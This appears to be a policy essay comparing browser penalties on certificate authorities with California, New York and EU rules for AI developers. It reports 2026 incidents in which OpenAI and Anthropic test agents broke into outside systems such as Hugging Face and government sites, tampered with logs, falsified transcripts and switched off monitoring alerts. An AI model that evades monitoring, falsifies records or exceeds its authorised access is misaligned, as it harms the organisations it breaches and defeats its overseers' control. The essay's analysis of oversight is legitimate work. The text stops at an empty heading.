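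Evidence about risk comes largely from the incident reports that CAs must file on Bugzilla, Mozilla's public bug tracker. If a CA misses a deadline for fixing a problem, such as the one for revoking certificates, it must file a second report on the delay. The reports let readers compare what a CA promised after one incident with what it did in the next. Google commits to judging incidents on these public disclosures. Its staff also look for faults with their own monitoring tools, and one employee raised Entrust's missing link.

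A report by the Spanish CA Firmaprofesional, *Firmaprofesional* (clopez, 2026), shows how much the format gets companies to disclose. Google told the company in July 2026 that six of its intermediate certificates broke a new rule, and the company then found a seventh. In its timeline, the company recorded that it had left three messages from Chrome unanswered since 2024 and had twice confirmed that it intended to comply with the policy. It would be unlikely to have mentioned the unanswered messages in a report written only for its customers. It blamed a migration plan that nobody had matched to Google's deadline, and it listed repairs with due dates.

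### Penalties and routine retirements

Firmaprofesional was losing its place in Chrome for a different reason than Entrust did. Since 15 June 2026, Google has required roots in Chrome's store to serve only website certificates. Seven of Firmaprofesional's intermediates served other purposes, such as timestamping, and had never issued a website certificate. Google set a cut-off of 30 September 2026. Firmaprofesional did not ask for an exemption or offer a replacement root, and by the end of August it had moved its website customers to DigiCert's platform. IZENPE, another CA, asked in 2025 to postpone the removal of an old root, and Google applied a log-date cut-off while IZENPE moved its customers to an outside provider.

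Other removals involve no breach. Google and Mozilla are retiring roots whose keys are more than 15 years old, because a key becomes riskier the longer it stays in use. Google's policy and Mozilla's *CA/Root CA Lifecycles* both set 15 April 2026 as the retirement date for roots with keys created in 2006 and 2007. Google will also limit each CA to two roots from September 2027.

According to DigiCert's customer notice, *Google Chrome Root Removal* (2026), Chrome stopped accepting new certificates from three of DigiCert's roots on 1 July 2026. Firmaprofesional was moving its customers to DigiCert that summer, which indicates that DigiCert had kept its standing. The cut-off can look identical to a site owner in all these cases, but a CA retiring an old root can usually replace it with a new one, while a penalised CA must first persuade Google to trust it again.

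### Vague standards and one dominant browser

Critics who call Google's removal policy vague can point to its wording. Google keeps full discretion and may remove a root that does not provide "a broad service to all browser users", according to the Chrome Root Program's *Apply for Inclusion*. Google has not published a number of incidents or late revocations that triggers removal, so a CA cannot tell how close it is to being removed.

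*Beyond Distrust, what can a root program do?*, an essay by a former CA engineer, makes the opposite complaint, that root programs seemed to do nothing about late revocation short of removing a CA. It notes that Let's Encrypt, a very large non-profit CA, also once failed to revoke certificates on time, which led to a new tool that lets a CA tell its customers' software to renew early. The comparison gives some support to Google's emphasis on how a CA responds, since Let's Encrypt produced a remedy while Entrust repeated its promises. It is also consistent with root programs being more patient with very large CAs. Root programs do have measures short of removal. Google can order extra audits, and in 2025 it threatened to limit which domains Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock could issue certificates for if they broke the policy during the wind-down.

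The rules beneath the standard are precise. They set a five-day deadline for revocation, and anyone could count the certificates Entrust had not revoked in time. Mozilla reached the same conclusion as Google from the same public record, which is the best evidence that the Entrust decision was not arbitrary. The criticism has more force for Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, because outsiders can read their incident reports but cannot know which ones Google held against them.

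Google's dominance is harder to dispute. Before Mozilla had ruled, Entrust arranged for SSL.com to issue its certificates, which suggests that Chrome's decision was enough on its own to force the change. Google's rules also have effects beyond Chrome. Ristić (2025), in *Web PKI Ditches TLS Client Authentication*, described how Google's demand for roots dedicated to websites was pushing CAs to stop using the same roots for other purposes, including secure email and software signing. In Chrome Root Program's *Moving Forward Together*, Google says it may make some changes only in its own policy, because not every CA under the Baseline Requirements wants to serve Chrome. That is true, but few CAs that sell website certificates can do without Chrome's trust.

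These removals also tend to strengthen the large CAs that remain. DigiCert took over Symantec's customers in 2017 and Firmaprofesional's in 2026, and Sectigo took over Entrust's. Each transfer made the penalty easier on site owners but left more of the web dependent on a company that would be harder to remove.

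## California and EU law: what an AI developer can be penalised for, and how much

Chrome's policy leaves the decision to remove a company to Google, so Google could remove Entrust without showing that it had broken a set number of rules. California and EU laws give officials less freedom with AI developers, because they list the breaches that lead to a penalty, name who may act and cap the fine. As of mid-November 2026, no developer appears to have paid a fine under either law, although California has sued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, under older laws.

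### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the act covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Its main duties apply to large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

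A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain, among other things, how the developer decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, how it responds, how it uses outside assessors, and how it handles risks from its own internal use of the model. The law covers catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

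Under SB 53, each AI developer decides for itself which capabilities are too dangerous and which safeguards are good enough. A certificate authority must follow the Baseline Requirements as well as its own rules, but on these questions SB 53 holds an AI developer only to its own rules.

The developer can also rewrite its safety framework, and has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and its reasons. A developer could therefore relax a safeguard and release the model it was meant for before the public learned of the change.

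With each new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can do this in the system card, the report on a model's testing that developers usually issue at release. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use of its models, normally every three months.

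Serious incidents go to the same office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
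- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

These reports and the summaries on internal use are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymised annual overview, so nobody outside government will be able to compare what a developer promised after one incident with what it did in the next, as outsiders could with Entrust. Employees who work on these risks may take concerns to the Attorney General, and the law forbids developers to retaliate against them. These employees may therefore be the most likely source of evidence on anything a developer has not published.

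A large developer faces a civil penalty if it fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a materially false or misleading statement about its risks or its compliance, or breaks its own framework. The penalty depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue for it. The law provides no power to stop a release or withdraw a model.

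According to a California Legislature analysis, lawmakers cut the maximum penalty in an earlier version from $10 million to $1 million, limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and removed assessments of internal use from public view.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

The closest thing so far to a case built from public records began within weeks of the law taking effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, along with its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026). Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity under the company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, then alleged that OpenAI had skipped safeguards that the framework required at that level.

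The disputed safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, hides what it can do or sabotages safety research. Fortune (2026) describes them as misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment, so they concern OpenAI's own heavy use of the model as much as its customers' use.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". According to the system card, the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, based on proxy tests and the opinion of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. It admitted that it had no definitive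 way to measure long-range autonomy.

There are two disagreements, one about what the rule meant and one about what the model could do. On the rule, Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. This is a fair point, because an interpretation first published alongside the model it exempts deserves less weight than one published beforehand. OpenAI did at least state its reading openly at the time, whereas WoSign denied what it had done until there was proof in the logs.

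The Midas Project noted that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. This casts doubt on OpenAI's judgement of the later model's abilities but does not refute it, since a model can lead its rivals and still fall short of whatever level OpenAI had in mind. Outsiders can't check, because OpenAI set the level, chose the tests and ran them.

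The Midas Project's method resembles Andrew Ayer's search of the certificate logs in 2017. It compared two documents that OpenAI had published, so anyone could repeat the comparison. But Ayer could ask the owner of example.com whether it had authorised the certificates. There is no equivalent person to ask whether OpenAI had its safeguards in place, or whether the model needed them.

A court's ruling is hard to predict. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. It has no such exception for breaking the framework, so an honest misreading would not automatically protect OpenAI. The Attorney General would still have to prove what the framework required. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, but a safety framework isn't a contract, and the law gives no guidance on how to interpret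 a framework.

No official has publicly decided the question. In February the Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny an investigation. No public action on the allegation appears to have followed in the nine months since. Entrust had also cited ambiguity in its defence, and Google penalised it within four months. The Midas Project could put its case to the public and to the Attorney General, but it could not sue.

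The Midas Project later complained in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that developers write the standards by which they assess themselves, and that their commitments tend to give way when they conflict with releasing a model. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, had called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because the law requires only that a developer adopt a plan of its choice, change it when necessary, and not violate it or lie about it.

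### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project's next allegation depends less on interpretation. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with the new law. In it, OpenAI promised to assess each new model and assign it a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Each tier would trigger particular safeguards.

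Forlini (2026) reported on 14 September, in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contain no tiers and no sections on the four categories. OpenAI had instead published assessments under the older Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project says that framework does not cover loss of control, and alleges that OpenAI has broken SB 53 at least three times in 2026.

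OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" it had complied. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, and said the newer document explains how its practices meet particular legal requirements. OpenAI may be arguing that assessments under the old framework also satisfy the newer document. That could work for cyber risk, since OpenAI assessed GPT-6 Astra's cyber capabilities and put them in its highest category. The argument is much harder to make for loss of control if the older framework has no such category.

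OpenAI could also say that it assigned the tiers and never promised to publish them. But SB 53 requires a large developer to publish summaries of the assessments it makes under its framework and of their results. OpenAI should therefore have published summaries of any assessments it did, and if it did none, it seems to have broken its own rules. Anyone can confirm that the tiers are missing, much as Chrome's staff could see that a link was missing from Entrust's certificates.

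### Incidents outside SB 53 and the November lawsuit

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI models that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This did not trigger SB 53's reporting or penalty rules, according to a Politico report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. That is plausible because three of the four kinds of incident the law defines involve physical injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and the fourth covers deception only when it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

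OpenAI, which had lobbied against the bill in 2025, asked California in August to extend the law to models still in training or under test. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, chief executive of an AI control company, said the change could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, which would find the cost harder to bear, but that the protections might still be necessary.

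Attorney General Rob Bonta used other laws when he sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. The title of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The unfair competition claim covers both unauthorised access to other organisations' systems and OpenAI's public statements. The state alleges that OpenAI promised strict controls and constant oversight of its tests but broke its own internal policies. A developer's published promises can therefore be used against it even where SB 53 does not apply. The state's nuisance claim is that the tests endangered the public.

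California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money it obtained unfairly and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It is also asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The two named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during tests. If the court counted 80 violations, the penalties would total $400,000. If it counted every customer who saw a misleading promise, they could be far larger. The court's orders might matter more than either sum, because SB 53 provides only for fines.

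According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, so the state could find out little. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press, in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. Symantec similarly objected in 2017 that Google had singled it out. No court has yet ruled on any of the claims in the lawsuit.

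### Registering AI auditors

California has also begun to regulate the people who check AI developers. On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, told CBS News that the state could not expect the industry to "grade its own homework" (*California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*).

From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 will require anyone who sells or conducts a covered AI audit in California to register with the state's Government Operations Agency, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. A covered audit examines the controls a developer needs to comply with state law. Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. They may not take on an audit if a financial or other interest would likely impair their objectivity,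 and they may not evaluate their own earlier work. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the audited company within the previous 12 months.

SB 813 adds voluntary audits by government-approved auditors called Independent Verification Organizations. An audit can help a developer limit its legal liability for harm. Browser makers require CAs to undergo audits, but neither law requires this of AI developers.

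Registration would at least let the state keep an auditor out of the Californian market, whereas Mozilla's ban on Ernst & Young Hong Kong covered only audits submitted to Mozilla. The ten-year rule would also let investigators look at an auditor's working papers after a failure. But the independence rules would not address thin sampling, a weakness of CrossCert's audit.

Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September that brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year. It also raised the possibility of placing approved auditors inside AI companies.

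### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles SB 53 but has some stricter terms. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has passed its own version, SB 315. The Next Web describes the requirements in both states as stronger than California's and notes that OpenAI supported both laws.

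### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. It presumes that a model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A voluntary code of practice sets out ways to comply, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, while providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

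Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce them. It acts through its AI Office and has several powers:

- **Information.** Under Article 91 the Commission can demand documents and information from a provider.
- **Evaluation.** If the answers are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Article 92 lets it request access through the provider's interfaces or to the source code.
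- **Measures.** Article 93 lets it ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- **Fines.** Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask for steps to reduce a risk only if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk in the EU. The clause on restriction and withdrawal has no such condition, although every measure must be necessary and appropriate. The AI Office may first open a structured dialogue, and if the provider offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Mozilla also asked Entrust for commitments, but it could not make them binding and could only judge whether to believe them.

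Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission requests that a provider withdraw its model and does not carry out the withdrawal itself. Google can distrust a certificate authority without its cooperation, but a provider that ignored the Commission's request could keep offering its model, and the Commission's remedy under the Act would be a fine.

Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, a provider can be fined if it intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, fails to answer a request for information or answers it misleadingly, fails to comply with a requested measure, or denies access for an evaluation. California complained that OpenAI had held back information. Under the EU Act, withholding information could be an offence in itself, with the same maximum fine as the underlying breach.

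Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its reply. It must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and take account of any commitments the provider made under the code. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission does not appear to have announced any fine or withdrawal so far, though a fine within the first few months would have been very quick. It may have sent requests for information, which it does not have to make public.

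### The caps against a turnover of $40 billion

Consider a developer with a worldwide turnover of $40 billion in the previous year. The table sets out the most it could pay.

| Law | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | Share of $40 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Attorney General | $1 million per violation | 0.0025% |
| New York, RAISE Act | Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 0.0025%, then 0.0075% |
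| EU, AI Act | European Commission | 3% of turnover, or €15 million if higher | 3%, or $1.2 billion |

The developer would earn $1 million in about 13 minutes and $1.2 billion in about 11 days. It would have to commit 1,200 violations of SB 53, each penalised at the maximum, to owe California as much as the EU could demand in one fine. The Midas Project alleges at least three violations by OpenAI. If a court found that the developer had committed three, it would owe at most $3 million. For a company of this size, the publicity would probably matter more than the money.

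SB 53 doesn't define how to count violations, so total penalties could be larger. A court might count a missing assessment as one violation, one per risk category, or one per model. If the developer failed to assess four risk categories for each of three models, twelve maximum penalties would still total only 0.03% of its turnover.

The EU's percentage cap grows with the company, but it is based on the previous year's turnover. If the developer had doubled its turnover to $40 billion in the current year, the Commission would calculate the cap from the previous year's $20 billion, and the maximum would be $600 million. For small providers, the fixed amount is the higher limit. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million, and a provider with a turnover of €50 million could in theory be fined 30% of that. California's cap is also highest relative to revenue for the smallest companies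 it covers, but even at the $500 million threshold for large developers, the maximum for one violation is only 0.2% of revenue.

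## AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026: what the records showed and what followed

In 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing or training reached the open internet and broke into other organisations' systems, which neither company had intended. The evidence was in the companies' private records, so outsiders learned of a break-in only if the victim noticed it or the company published it or let investigators in. By late November, no regulator or court appeared to have fined an AI developer over a break-in by its own agents. The consequences for developers were mostly delayed products and the cost of investigations.

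### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI announced this the next day and later added dated updates to the announcement (OpenAI, 2026).

Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out about the attack. Drawing on a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference on 5 August, Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI investigated internally, asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. The California Department of Justice writes that, by OpenAI's own account, the company knew nothing until Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. Either way, OpenAI's monitoring had not stopped the attack, and the company learned of its responsibility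 through the victim.

Hugging Face published its own technical account before OpenAI did. According to Fortune (2026), that account supported OpenAI's claim that the agents had no malicious aim and were looking for answers to a test. Hugging Face had little reason to favor OpenAI, so its account is better evidence than OpenAI's own claim.

OpenAI's full report came out on 26 August, six weeks after the attack. In it, the company admitted that the behaviour behind the attack had emerged in its research environment in May, as CyberScoop's *OpenAI* relates, and that it had missed several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The report also states that the guardrails on OpenAI's released products would have flagged the attack as unsafe, but the models were running under reduced safeguards, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face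 incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI therefore had a way to detect the attack but was not using it where the risk was greatest.

### Investigators by invitation

OpenAI also let three outsiders examine its records, two from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices and published their findings on the same day as OpenAI's report. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) states that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They worked without pay, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

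OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to investigate only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That left out May and June, when the behaviour developed and staff missed the warnings, and the week in which OpenAI worked out what had happened. CrossCert, Symantec's Korean partner, had similarly limited what its auditors sampled. The METR and Redwood findings are probably reliable on how the agents behaved, but they are much less informative about how the company did.

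On the forum LessWrong, a reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* blamed OpenAI for this, not the investigators. The reader wanted investigators to have full editorial independence and the kind of access that the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gets after a crash. The reader thought the law should require this for serious incidents if companies would not grant it. California's complaint that OpenAI had answered its subpoenas with little more than public material somewhat supports this argument.

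### Anthropic's review and the Medicare portal

Anthropic looked through its test records only after OpenAI's announcement. On 30 July, nine days later, it reported that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests, the earliest in April. CircleID's *AI Duties Are Being Written but the Protocol Layer Is Missing*, an opinion piece by a developer promoting his own monitoring standard, points out that the transcripts had been on Anthropic's servers for about three months and that the company had no plan to examine them. The developer has an interest in the subject, but the dates come from Anthropic. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

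In June, OpenAI's agents entered a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten weeks later. By 26 September it had warned more than 100 organisations about its agents' activity, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). These included four Australian government bodies, according to Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*. The number of Australian government sites involved soon reached six, after OpenAI found that agents had obtained unpublished bushfire data from a New South Wales site.

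OpenAI says it prefers to notify an organisation whenever its agents may have exposed a security gap, even if the information they reached might have been public. A notification therefore doesn't necessarily mean that agents got into the organisation's systems.

OpenAI blamed the delay on the volume of its records. newmoney's *AI agents* reports that the company was working through 50 petabytes, or about 50 million gigabytes, month by month. AI systems read the records at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. OpenAI expected to find more incidents, some of them months old. The volume explains why the search was slow once it began, but not why nobody had checked the June records that month.

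The review also found that agents had uploaded 53 images to outside hosting sites. ChatGPT users had supplied the images, and OpenAI had used them in training. According to Sözcü's *Kullanıcıların ChatGPT'ye yüklediği fotoğraflar ortalığa saçıldı*, OpenAI could not warn the users because it had separated the images from their accounts to protect privacy. The same report says that OpenAI confirmed unauthorised access to sites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the US Commerce Department.

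### What a public log would have changed

Suppose each developer had to make three kinds of entry in a public log: one before a risky test, a daily fingerprint of the test's transcripts and network records, and one soon after discovering an incident.

Hugging Face would have gained little, because it detected the attack itself. An entry showing that OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests that week might have given Hugging Face someone to call between 13 and 20 July. The entry would not have identified the target, because OpenAI did not know who it was.

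A log might not have helped at all with Anthropic's break-ins. Andrew Ayer could search the certificate logs for Symantec's mistakes because certificates are public. Test transcripts can contain private data and descriptions of security holes, so a log could hold only their fingerprints, which reveal nothing about the contents. The fingerprints would have proved that Anthropic had the evidence in April, but someone at Anthropic would still have had to read the transcripts to find it.

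A certificate log is at risk from a CA or log operator who might alter an entry, but OpenAI's private records were also at risk from the agents. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the joint investigation, says that agents tried to tamper with logs, and noze reports that 7% of the transcripts examined were falsified. In October OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring, according to the Associated Press. Daily fingerprints held outside the agents' reach would expose any later change to a record, but not a transcript that was false when the system recorded it.

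Compulsory incident entries would have helped most by giving the state and the public the total number of incidents, and their dates, without a subpoena. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, citing NBC News, reports that OpenAI had made public 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it had admitted to California. Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026) puts the public number at 28.

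A public entry that named a victim could attract other attackers before the victim had fixed the fault. A developer could instead log the fingerprint of its private warning and publish the text later. Outsiders could then check that Australia's warning went out on 10 September and see how long the developer had known. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach doesn't object to OpenAI changing its account, because a dated correction preserves what a company knew and when, but he would object to silent changes. OpenAI dated its updates but published them on its own website, so readers have to trust it not to revise them.

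METR has proposed something close to such a log, though not necessarily a public one. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to record incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings.

### Steps the developers imposed on themselves

The most burdensome measures so far were those the developers imposed on themselves. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving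 our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

OpenAI announced a second pause in late September, saying it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traced the pause to an agent that got round network limits on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents probing US government sites in the summer. OpenAI then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. The decision to shelve it came from new tests rather than directly from the old records, though OpenAI was probably more cautious after July.

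OpenAI also changed how it worked:

- Its August report promised tighter isolation of research systems, regular automated security tests, monitoring of the models' written reasoning and a central team for incidents.
- About a quarter of the engineers responsible for its production systems moved to security work that month, according to a Reuters source cited in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*.
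- On 3 November it raised its rewards for people who report security flaws, to as much as $172,000.
- On 16 November it announced that four independent evaluators would monitor its systems during testing before release, according to Mills (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*.

California sued the same day, but the lawsuit probably didn't prompt the last of these, because Altman had promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment to resident outside evaluators.

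Nobody has published what the pauses cost, but two days of the review of records cost as much as the largest fine California's SB 53 allows for a single violation. Investigating the failure therefore cost OpenAI far more than that fine. But OpenAI decided when its pauses ended. It said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards, and no outsider had to agree. WoSign, by contrast, could return only after a waiting period that Mozilla set and an audit by a firm it had not used before.

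### What others imposed

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | Action | Result known by late November |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 August | Attorneys general from a coalition of 15 states | Wrote to OpenAI demanding that it stop the tests behind the attack until it could show they were safe | OpenAI paused some training |
| September | Senator Josh Hawley | Opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack | None |
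| September | California's Attorney General | Opened an investigation, served a subpoena and sued on 16 November | Awaiting a ruling |
| 29 September | A public interest law group | Asked a court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again | OpenAI called the suit meritless |
| 29 September | The White House and six technology companies | Signed an accord on AI safety | Voluntary |
| 30 September | Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency | Confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers | None |

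In Australia, the disclosures also led to a hearing in Sydney, from which no penalty appears to have followed.

In Iowa Attorney General's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), the states argued that OpenAI had never confirmed that its supposedly isolated test environment was isolated. They also wanted protection for employees who report misconduct, according to Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. OpenAI's August pause came closest to compliance, but it covered training for release, while the attack began in a cybersecurity test. It is hard to know whether the letter influenced the pause.

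Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that the FTC inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role in the July attack. The inquiry therefore can't be counted simply as a consequence of the attack, though the incidents may have widened or hastened it.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that the accord does not bind the companies. It gives nobody a power like that of browser makers to exclude a certificate authority that breaks the Baseline Requirements.

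The two lawsuits are therefore the most serious outside pressure. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the law group's argument that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents". If a court accepted this, any defence that the agents had acted against instructions would be weaker. California's case began about four months after the attack, roughly the time Google took to penalise Entrust, but California still has to prove its claims, whereas Google's penalty took effect through its announcement.

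Anthropic had faced no comparable suit by then, although California was examining it too, according to *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026). Mozilla had treated Comodo, which reported its breach at once, more gently than DigiNotar, which hid its own. Anthropic's openness may likewise have earned it gentler treatment, but it also reported far fewer incidents than OpenAI, so openness may not be the reason.

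### OpenAI's growing count and Symantec's

OpenAI publicly reported one attack in July 2026, and by late September it had reported warning more than 100 organisations. Symantec's count of improper test certificates similarly rose from 23 to more than 2,600 within two weeks in 2015. Neither company had kept track of its failures, and each found more only after an outsider detected the first.

Google searched public logs to find the certificates that Symantec had missed. OpenAI found many of its later incidents itself, in records nobody else could search, although KPBS notes that outside researchers found some. A rising count therefore reflects badly on OpenAI's earlier monitoring but fairly well on its later search. California's stronger charge is that OpenAI already knew of about 50 incidents that it had not made public. Google did not accuse Symantec of concealing certificates it had found.

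The numbers are also less comparable than they look. The Baseline Requirements define misissuance, and anyone can count certificates, but developers and officials have no agreed definition of a loss of control, and one incident may affect several organisations or none. The Decoder reports that METR recorded dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, so OpenAI's total may be high partly because the company searched hardest or counted most broadly. OpenAI has not published the full list that would settle this.

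The harm is clearer in OpenAI's case than in Symantec's. Hugging Face confirmed that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, whereas nobody identified a victim of Symantec's certificates. But Symantec's faulty certificates were the kind of product it sold, while the break-ins involved experimental OpenAI models with reduced safeguards, so refusing to use ChatGPT would not have protected Hugging Face.

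OpenAI and Symantec also had different reasons to disclose. California built part of its case on OpenAI's own reports, so a developer that published less would have given the state less evidence. Symantec could not choose to disclose less after June 2016, when logging its certificates became compulsory.

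## Which browser penalties could be applied to AI developers

Most browser penalties have a workable counterpart for AI developers, but parties other than browser makers would have to impose them, often on weaker evidence. Browser makers could reject a certificate authority's certificates without asking a court, and public logs held the certificates that justified the rejection. The officials now dealing with AI developers have neither advantage.

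### How the certificate cases differ

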